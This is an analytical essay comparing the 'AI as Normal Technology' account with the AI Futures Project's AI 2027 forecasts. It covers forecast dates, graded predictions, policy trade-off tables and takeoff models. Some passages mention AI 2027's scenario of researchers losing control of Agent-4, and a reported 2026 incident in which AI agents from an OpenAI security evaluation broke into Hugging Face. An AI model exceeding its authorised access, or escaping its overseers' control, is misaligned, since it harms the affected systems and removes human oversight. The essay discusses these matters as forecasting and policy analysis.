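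The AI Futures Project could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to state a probability of transformative AI by some date, so it guessed from their analogy with industrialisation. Electrification followed industrialisation by 50 to 100 years, so the team thought they might place the next stage of AI that far away, but it could not tell whether they would accept 25 years or 200. The team expects transformative AI in probably less than 25 years. If it is right, the normal-technology account does not cover the decisive period. The joint statement later came close to giving a date, since fifty years in which there are still jobs that people do best would put the end of the normal period after 2075.

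The analogy also assumes slow change, which is the point in dispute. Someone in 1780 could safely ignore electric power because it was generations away. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff. That choice follows from their forecast of slow change, so it cannot support the forecast. It also doesn't much help a reader who gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance and wants to know what to expect if one happens.

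The record of earlier attempts is a better argument for the refusal. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that described the coming years one by one. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast with one of them. Scott Alexander is kinder to the post in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that someone who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The two verdicts are compatible if most of the errors are in the social predictions. Kokotajlo has acknowledged, for example, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

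One man's predictions over a few years are a small sample, but they are a reason to trust the benchmark scores in *AI 2027* more than its committee votes and treaties. They are also a reason for caution about the normal-technology account, because gradual adoption is a prediction about society too. Narayanan and Kapoor base that prediction on how electricity and other technologies spread, which is stronger evidence than a story if AI spreads in the same way.

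### The authors' own dates

When *AI 2027* came out, none of its three main authors had a median forecast for strong AGI as early as 2027. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening.

| Author | Median at publication, April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

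The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication his estimate was later, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The team also still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives strong AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

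After the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the team complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

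Over a longer period, the dates have mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts implied a median of about 2070. His median was 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were inclined to expect AGI soon. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after AI did much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had predicted, and to 2031 by the time *AI 2027* appeared. In July 2025 he moved it later, to 2033, because the team had corrected errors in its model and METR had published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Revisions of this size show that both forecasters respond to evidence, but also that a particular year deserves little weight, since Lifland's median moved by 29 years in about four.

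Much of the team's work in 2026 concerns an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August the team's forecasts had shortened slightly since the spring, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo thought that AI had doubled the speed of coding, that this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Together these estimates imply a date around the spring of 2028. Brendan Halstead, a new forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

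These dates are for a system that may be good only at coding, so they are not comparable with the medians for strong AGI. Kokotajlo's newer date is 2028, the same as his April 2025 median for strong AGI, but this does not mean he has returned to his old view. In February he allowed about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland allowed about two.

The conditions attached to the forecasts have changed as well. The team admitted in August that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some authors had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. Its forecasts now describe what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast includes the slowing effects of courts, regulators and wary customers. Someone who predicts "2028 if nothing intervenes" can agree with someone who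 predicts "much later, because things will intervene", though they may disagree about how likely intervention is.

### How far the story has kept pace

*AI 2027* gives many dates and figures that its authors can check. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) concluded that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the story's speed. The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after *AI 2027* was published. At 65% speed, those 21 months take about 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence from December 2027 to about mid-2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, it put the takeoff later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

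The 65% depends on how the team combines its results. It sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The team judged most of the qualitative predictions, such as the one about impressive but unreliable agents, to be on pace. But it had put the leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and the AI Futures Project now estimated a lead of at most two months.

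In August the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then it had removed some of the older predictions, so part of the rise may come from the change in questions. The team also listed predictions that had proved wrong. China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects as the story describes, American companies had secured their systems less well than in the story, and public attention to AI, as measured by one survey, had barely changed. These errors mostly concern institutions and the public, which fits the pattern of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions.

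Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI thought the February grade was too generous. He argued on Second Thoughts that the most important prediction was uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up its own development, and that the team had scored this at only 17%. He thought the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are further from real-world ability.

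Kokotajlo and Lifland replied under the post that the 17% came largely from an error about the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose the team had thought that AI made research 20% faster in April 2025 and had predicted 50% for early 2026, but later decided that the true figures were 5% and 25%. From the old starting point, the speed-up has grown by 5 points, which is 17% of the predicted 30. From the corrected one, it has grown by 20 points, or two thirds of the prediction. Newman accepted the correction and edited his post. The defence is fair about the rate of progress, but a lower starting point still means that AI has further to go before it can transform research. Lifland also called the uplift figure an educated guess, since nobody can observe it directly.

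The two sides could agree on revenue figures and still interpret them differently. By the time of the exchange, the leading company's revenue had passed the story's prediction. Newman estimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $60 billion. He called this crazily high for such a young technology but crazily low for systems as capable as their benchmark scores imply. He took the shortfall as a sign that businesses find AI hard to integrate. Lifland thought that stories of difficult integration should count for little compared with growth on that scale.

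A commenter on Newman's post said that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one in which life continues normally until early 2027 and another in which everything changes at once, and that the first does not imply the second. This limits what can be concluded from the grades, because so far they mainly cover years in which both camps expected AI to improve quickly and everyday life to change little. Newman had written that the two views' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI. Lifland objected that there should be plenty of evidence before then, though people would have to look for it carefully, and Newman changed the sentence to say that they do not diverge "much".

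### Self-improvement and the normal-technology account

While the fast-takeover authors were changing their dates, Narayanan and Kapoor were changing how they discussed recursive self-improvement. In April 2025 they claimed that their argument for slow effects would hold however fast AI methods improved. In September they wrote that self-improvement was "not a crux" for them, and conceded only in a footnote that it would make them more likely to be wrong. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it, and saw many more unsolved research problems in the way than they had before.

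In his July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. The April version had no such exception. He limited the exception by arguing that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric power, and he thinks the equivalent change has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. He said that he takes self-improvement seriously but isn't very worried about it.

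In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the evidence that society needs to adapt, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. They say they take the idea seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and they want to test those forecasts. They have kept their central thesis, and still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

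Self-improvement has therefore gone from a footnote to the top of a research agenda, while the conclusion has stayed the same. Part of the reason is that Narayanan was speaking to researchers worried about their own jobs, and a new laboratory needs open questions. But the July wording also narrows the account, which once applied to any speed of progress in AI methods and now applies only to speeds short of a discontinuity. Narayanan does not say how large or sudden a change would have to be to count as one. The AI Futures Project insists that its model contains no discontinuities, only continuous growth that becomes very steep, so the exception, read literally, might not cover the event the project predicts.

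Nobody has yet shown that AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, though the AI Futures Project, which reports the surveys, suspects these estimates are too high. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but it thinks this result is too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, a rating it produced with its own models. OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an automated research intern. People set the priorities, and the intern handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The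 evidence that AI can do open-ended research is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them, though two cases are limited evidence. AI research can sustain its own acceleration only if each improvement speeds up the search for the next by enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find, and none of these figures measures that.

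### The years still in dispute

Once the claims are matched, the two sides disagree mainly about the period from about 2030 to 2075 and expect much the same before then. For the early 2030s, they disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive. The fast-takeover authors give it better than even odds by 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it any time soon. That looks like a difference in estimates, and the two sides could argue about a single probability if Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to state one.

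The two sides respond to news differently, which suggests that the difference between them is also structural. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates when they learned more about how much AI helps programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that even a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their account, because they think the slow steps come after it. Better data on coding speed could therefore move the fast-takeover dates by years without moving Narayanan and Kapoor's at all. Evidence that an AI company's self-improving systems were overcoming obstacles outside the company would affect both accounts, and under Narayanan's July exception it would count against his account.

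## Separating forecasts from recommendations

Both accounts of AI's future combine forecasts with recommendations, and evidence against one part may not weaken the other. For example, two people who agreed on when every AI development between now and 2075 would happen could still want different laws.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. A reader can accept one of these and reject the others. AI might be normal today and stop being normal in 2032. Or it might already be abnormal, and the policies that suit a normal technology might still be the best available because the drastic alternatives would fail.

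A 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shows how easily people move from a forecast to advice. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan quotes this in his slides and adds that forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades, though apparently not because of any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton spoke, according to Prospect. Hinton's forecast may only have been early, but his advice was wrong because it also relied on the false premise that hospitals hire fewer people once a machine does their main task better.

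### Taking "can" apart from "should"

Narayanan and Kapoor often put a forecast and a recommendation in one sentence, as when they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The forecast is that people can keep control of AI far more advanced than today's, and the recommendation is that they should. The AI Futures Project accepts the recommendation but denies the forecast, at least for systems well above human level. The two sides therefore disagree only about the forecast, although the word "should" makes the sentence sound like a statement of principle.

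Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence about dangerous uses is harder to separate into forecast and recommendation. They predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in high-stakes work, partly because the rules for high-risk AI are so onerous. When new dangerous uses appear, they add, "we can and must regulate them", as regulators did by introducing new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices. The prediction therefore depends partly on governments following their advice. If a government let hospitals use unsafe systems, AI would spread faster than they forecast because the government had not followed it. That makes the forecast hard to test, since its defenders could blame the government and keep their theory of diffusion.

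"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that drastic interventions designed for superintelligence would make things much worse "if AI turns out to be normal technology", a world in which it predicts familiar harms such as inequality. Kokotajlo could accept this conditional forecast and still want the interventions, because he thinks AI will probably not turn out to be normal. Basing a policy on the forecast requires judging how likely each world is and how bad a mistake would be in each.

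The AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Four are about facts, such as whether advanced AI will spread slowly. The other two are about priorities. One is that policymakers can set aside a category of "speculative" risks, and the other is that nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the facts, that would not settle the questions about priorities, because an unlikely risk can still be worth preparing for, as when people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

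*AI 2027* implies a recommendation, though it presents its story as a forecast and its authors hope it will not come true. In the story, a committee's vote about Agent-4 decides whether humanity survives. *AI 2027* forecasts that stopping at that moment would let researchers regain control. This becomes advice once a reader adds that survival is better than extinction, which most readers will do without noticing. Still, the slowdown ending does little to make slowing down attractive, since it leaves a small committee in charge of superintelligence.

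### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast about AI can change how much companies spend on it. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, thought the advantage of building superintelligence first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to get it. Drawing on this observation, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that believing AGI is inevitable pushes companies and states to race. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, that will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

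Suppose five companies would each spend heavily on AGI if they put the chance of anyone building it by 2032 above 20%, and modestly otherwise. The true chance is 10% if they all spend modestly and 40% if they all spend heavily. A forecaster who convinces the companies will be right whether she says 10% or 40%. If she says 25% as a compromise, she will be wrong, because the companies will spend heavily and the chance will rise to 40%. Forecasters could not use better data about chips or algorithms to decide between 10% and 40%, because the answer depends on which forecast the companies believe.

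*AI 2027* could lead readers to speed up AI development or to slow it down. Someone who reads about a Chinese rival two months behind may conclude that America must hurry, which is the opposite of the intended effect. But if a real committee voted to stop because its members had read the story, the race ending would have worked as a warning even though its prediction was wrong.

The normal-technology forecast also affects what people do. O'Reilly expects investors who follow the "normal technology" account to make different choices from those who follow the "AI singularity" account. A government that expects decades of gradual change might put off preparing for attacks, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not want it to.

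Fisher and Severini argue from the history of ideas and do not measure how much belief has changed anyone's spending. Enthusiasm can make a feasible technology arrive sooner, but it cannot make an infeasible one work or a dangerous one easy to control. Enthusiasm matters more for the date of strong AGI than for whether outside obstacles would limit AI that improves itself.

### Extraordinary powers or better defences

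In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the normal-technology account's slow economic forecast but not its advice. He found that the account fits much of the economic evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. But he asked what would follow if the account was wrong and AI began to improve itself. He wrote that the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Fisher and Severini expect that belief to start a race.

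Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* According to them, Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary regulation, including limits on what companies may sell. They admit that he implies support for such measures without specifying them.

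Proponents of the normal-technology account also concede that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. A criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using AI to attack one. Their argument depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can strengthen its defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan name three features of an extraordinary intervention. It acts on harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses normal government process, for example by emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider American chip export controls modest and place voluntary testing before release low on this scale. Requiring a licence for every new model would rank much higher.

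Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would be expensive and would not work for long. Trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimate that the models anyone can obtain are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then access to models that companies run on their own computers. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

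Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Software that automatically finds security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders came out ahead because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI helped design them. They don't claim the change will be painless. In the early days of computer worms, fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites.

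Two parts of this case are weaker than the rest. First, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that government powers over AI would keep growing, but their examples mostly show governments retreating. American officials once treated encryption software as an arms export, and courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions. In 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban bomb-making instructions on the internet, and Congress eventually passed a much narrower law. Only dynamite, which led to more FBI surveillance, fits the warning well. Second, they say that resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at this. They say they have yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where the two camps agree. Their recommendation therefore depends on a forecast that governments will improve, for which they offer little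 evidence.

### A chart and a word

In November, Kapoor and colleagues used a two-by-two chart to explain the position of their new laboratory, STABL. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place STABL at the top right, since it takes both seriously. At the top left are people who think superintelligence will overcome the bottlenecks, including many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. At the bottom right are those who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them.

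For example, someone at the top left expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and someone at the bottom right answers that clinical trials for new drugs take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow and ask how to speed them up, for instance with more testing in simulation.

The chart is less fair to proponents of the fast-takeover account. It groups them with people who often ignore bottlenecks, but in his debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo estimated how long factories would take to convert, including the obstacles. He thinks the bottlenecks are smaller, which may be wrong but is different from ignoring them.

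The chart also sorts people by their beliefs, but people with the same beliefs can make different recommendations. A teacher might expect AI to transform schools, know how slowly schools change, and want to use that slowness to keep AI out. Her beliefs put her at the top right, beside STABL, but her recommendation is close to what people at the bottom right would recommend. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with that group partly about values, since they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

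Two weeks later Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, attacked the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks what changed. She doesn't think AI has begun to work as advertised, and suspects that people have grown used to the false claims. She rejects the story that superintelligence is about to destroy humanity, because it leaves people with no power to respond. But she thinks calling AI "normal" also relies on a story, in which technology always moves towards progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who found that corporate and military interests shaped automation in postwar America, and she thinks the important question is who has the power to decide.

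Part of Watters's criticism does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course and want institutions to steer it. But "normal" can mean either common or acceptable, so readers can mistake a description for approval. The STABL announcement gives Watters some support. In it, Kapoor and colleagues write that defending the status quo for its own sake obstructs "technology-enabled societal progress", which assumes an answer to the question she is asking. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, objects that no general-purpose technology has ever been normal, because each transformed life in its own way. If that is right, the word describes very little and is mainly a recommendation.

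### The same odds, opposite policies

Suppose two legislators, Rosa and Ben, are considering a law that requires a licence for each powerful AI model. Both see a 10% chance that AI will become dangerous in a way that ordinary policy cannot handle. They rate the loss from the resulting disaster at 100, and both think licensing would cut it to 40. They differ only about the loss from needless licensing if AI stays normal. Rosa puts this loss at 3. Ben puts it at 12 because he cares more about lost medicines and government control of research.

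| Policy | Loss if AI turns dangerous (10%) | Loss if AI stays normal (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Licensing, by Rosa's values | 40 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Licensing, by Ben's values | 40 | 12 | 14.8 |

The last column multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results. Rosa votes for the law and Ben votes against it, although they agree about AI. They disagree because Ben assigns a larger loss to needless licensing. If *p* is the chance of danger and *c* is the loss from needless licensing, the law is worth having when 60 × *p* is greater than *c* × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above *c*/(*c* + 60). That threshold is about 5% for Rosa and about 17% for Ben, and their shared estimate of 10% lies between the two.

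Now suppose Rosa puts the chance of danger at 50% and Ben puts it at 2%, and the proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening costs 1 either way. It reduces a disaster's damage from 100 to 80 and, in a normal world, reduces the damage of ordinary attacks from 5 to 2.

| Policy | Loss if AI turns dangerous | Loss if AI stays normal | Expected loss for Rosa (50%) | Expected loss for Ben (2%) |
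|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 5 | 52.5 | 6.9 |
| Screening | 81 | 3 | 42 | 4.6 |

Both vote for screening because it is better in each world. No probability could change either vote, so they can leave their argument about AI unsettled. The joint statement's advice on transparency is a real example, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* is another. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are deeply wrong about AI but that their policy conclusions may be correct. It also argues that, because AI is abnormal, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

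Two people can find out which case they are in by each stating a probability and the threshold at which they would change their vote. If both estimates are on the same side of both thresholds, they have no policy dispute. If each would cast the other's vote after swapping probabilities, they disagree about the forecast, and evidence could settle the dispute. If they share a probability and still vote differently, they should compare the other numbers in the table.

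Some of those numbers also depend on facts. Ben's 12 combines an estimate of how much licensing would delay new medicines with a judgement about how bad the delay would be. The 40 is entirely a forecast, and it seems to be the number Kapoor and Narayanan would dispute in arguing against the law. If rival models catch up within months, licensing might cut the loss only from 100 to 95. The expected loss by Rosa's values would then be 12.2, and she would vote against the law as well. Their dispute with Thompson may therefore depend less on how dangerous AI is than on how long a government could keep a dangerous model scarce, which people can measure.

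Lawmakers can also change the numbers by redesigning the law. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* proposes that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they invoke emergency powers over AI, and that states should limit the scope and duration of those powers. Pennsylvania's voters similarly capped emergency declarations at 21 days in 2021, during the pandemic, unless the legislature extends them. If limits like these halved Ben's cost from 12 to 6, his expected loss under licensing would fall to 9.4, and he would vote with Rosa.

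A single column for "AI turns dangerous" may also hide too much. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine each route to catastrophe instead of quoting one overall probability, and that doing so usually leads them to less sweeping measures. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the agents were probably the company's own. The attack came out of a security evaluation OpenAI was running, so a law about which models companies may sell would not have prevented it. Tighter control of the test or better defences at Hugging Face might have.

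## Putting the normal-technology view into a takeoff model

A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about computing power, research and automation into dates. Three well-known models have web pages where readers can change the settings and see how the dates change. If the two camps differ only in their estimates, the settings Narayanan and Kapoor would choose should produce the slow, controllable future they describe.

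### Two models that start from computing power

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI coded the web version, which it introduces in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The model measures computing in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Davidson's median guess is that training an AI to do every cognitive task as well as a professional would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Companies get closer to that figure by using more chips and by finding algorithms that need less computing for the same result. The two together make up "effective compute". Spending on research improves both chips and algorithms, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

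The length of the takeoff depends largely on what Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, the difference between the computing needed for an AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and the computing needed for full automation. He estimates that full automation needs 10,000 times as much. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year across this gap, and perhaps a hundredfold. Automating the other 80% of tasks would take just under six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher. Some of that growth comes from AI doing research. Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast with AI handling 20% of its tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast with AI handling 40%. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

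The training requirement strongly affects the results. At 10^36 FLOP, Davidson gave a 25% chance that the takeoff would last less than a year and a 50% chance that it would last less than three. At 10^31, those chances rose to 40% and 70%. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without a requirement of at least 10^38. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model gave full automation in 2040 with its original settings, but that later data on chips and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

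Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar calculation inside a model of the world economy. One part converts investment into effective compute, another converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do, and a third converts automation into output, some of which is reinvested in chips and research. The default training requirement is about 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Once training reaches the lower edge of the FLOP gap, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds roughly another 15% of tasks. With median settings, AI can do all tasks by 2034.

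In GATE, a single benevolent planner decides how much of the world's output to invest, and uses AI for a task as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost. The model has no companies, voters or regulators. In *Announcing GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that this setup gives some unrealistic results. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. The hosts of an economics podcast, in the episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were astonished that the same defaults produced world growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI presents GATE as a way to explore assumptions, so these figures show the effects of assuming such a planner more than what to expect in 2027.

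### A model that starts from coding tasks

Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the training requirement by comparing AI with the human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks METR's time horizons are now better evidence. Its model plots the horizon against effective compute and extends the line to the horizon an automated coder would need, which gives the effective compute required. The model then estimates what share of coding AI can do at each lower level of effective compute, starting from a guess about how much AI helps programmers today. Finally, it runs forward in time, adding chips, staff and the help AI gives, until effective compute reaches the required level.

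After that milestone, the model relies mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. By then a company has plenty of coders but not enough computing power for all the experiments they could run, so it gains most by choosing better experiments. Whether progress explodes depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In the takeoff model published with *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, so ten doublings would take 13 years from the same six-month start. The newer model's takeoffs are faster than this because computing power and coding also improve, but the length of a takeoff still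 depends heavily on the ratio between successive doubling times. Successive doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the older model.

The date of the automated coder depends most on a different parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In the METR research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and points out that this one alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks nobody has defined time horizons well enough to pin down its value.

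Kokotajlo had similar worries in December 2025, when he wrote that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding if anyone had good data on it. By August 2026 he was doing so with rough estimates. The best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so the takeoff model was losing the input it was built on just as that input became most important.

### Where the normal-technology claims would go

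The table translates the main normal-technology claims into settings. Where a model has nothing that corresponds to a claim, the table says so.

| Normal-technology claim | Variable | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long tail of rare errors delays useful AI | How much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes (AI Futures Model) | No easier than the last | Automated coder in 2034 instead of 2029, with Kokotajlo's other settings |
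| Experiments limit research | Substitution between research labour and experiments | −1 or lower | Research at most twice as fast with the same experiments |
| Some research tasks always need people | The highest share of coding AI can reach (AI Futures Model) | Below 100%, where the default is 105% | The automated coder never arrives |
| Organisations change slowly | Frictions in investment and the labour market (GATE) | All switched on | Growth is slower at first but still explosive near full automation |
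| AI needs feedback from the real world | **No variable**; the training requirement is a crude stand-in | 10^38 FLOP or more | A takeoff of over ten years becomes possible in Davidson's model |
| New kinds of work keep appearing | **No variable** | – | – |
| Laws, safety rules and wary customers limit use | **No variable**, apart from a cap on the size of training runs in GATE | – | – |

The result for the long tail of errors depends on the other settings. A reader who made the same change on the AI Futures Project's web page got an automated coder in 2042. Kokotajlo also found that if horizons keep doubling every four months, as they have recently, the automated coder arrives in 2030 even if doublings never get easier.

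Someone who expects rare errors to matter could instead require a longer horizon. For the older model, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Lifland's figure is about 80 times as long, or roughly six doublings, which would add less than four years if the horizon doubles every seven months. Requiring a horizon a thousand times as long would add ten doublings, or just under six years. As long as horizons grow exponentially, no reasonable reliability requirement can produce a delay of several decades. To predict such a delay, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to claim that the growth will slow down.

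The time horizon also fits their claim badly. The AI Futures Model uses the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, but work such as booking travel requires much higher reliability. The model's users can only guess what horizon at 80% corresponds to near-perfect reliability. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether an automated coder needed a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

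The row about research tasks that always need people follows from how the model combines tasks. Each coding task is necessary, so a team that cannot do one of them produces nothing, however fast it does the rest. An automated coder has to match the whole human team without help, which it could never do if AI's share stopped at 95%. Kwa calls the default ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary, but the ceiling determines whether AI research ever runs without people in the model.

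### How one number sets a ceiling

The claim that experiments limit research can be checked by hand. The formula below, which economists call a constant-elasticity function, combines two inputs that cannot fully replace each other:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is research labour (including work by AI), and E is the number of experiments the company's chips can run. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. L and E both start at 1, so R is also 1. Labour then grows without limit while the number of experiments stays the same.

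If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L, which is 0.01 when labour has grown a hundredfold. As the labour term shrinks, R approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). The ceiling is 32 when ρ = −0.2, 2 when ρ = −1, and about 1.2 when ρ = −4.

| Substitution parameter ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
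|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | About 100 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

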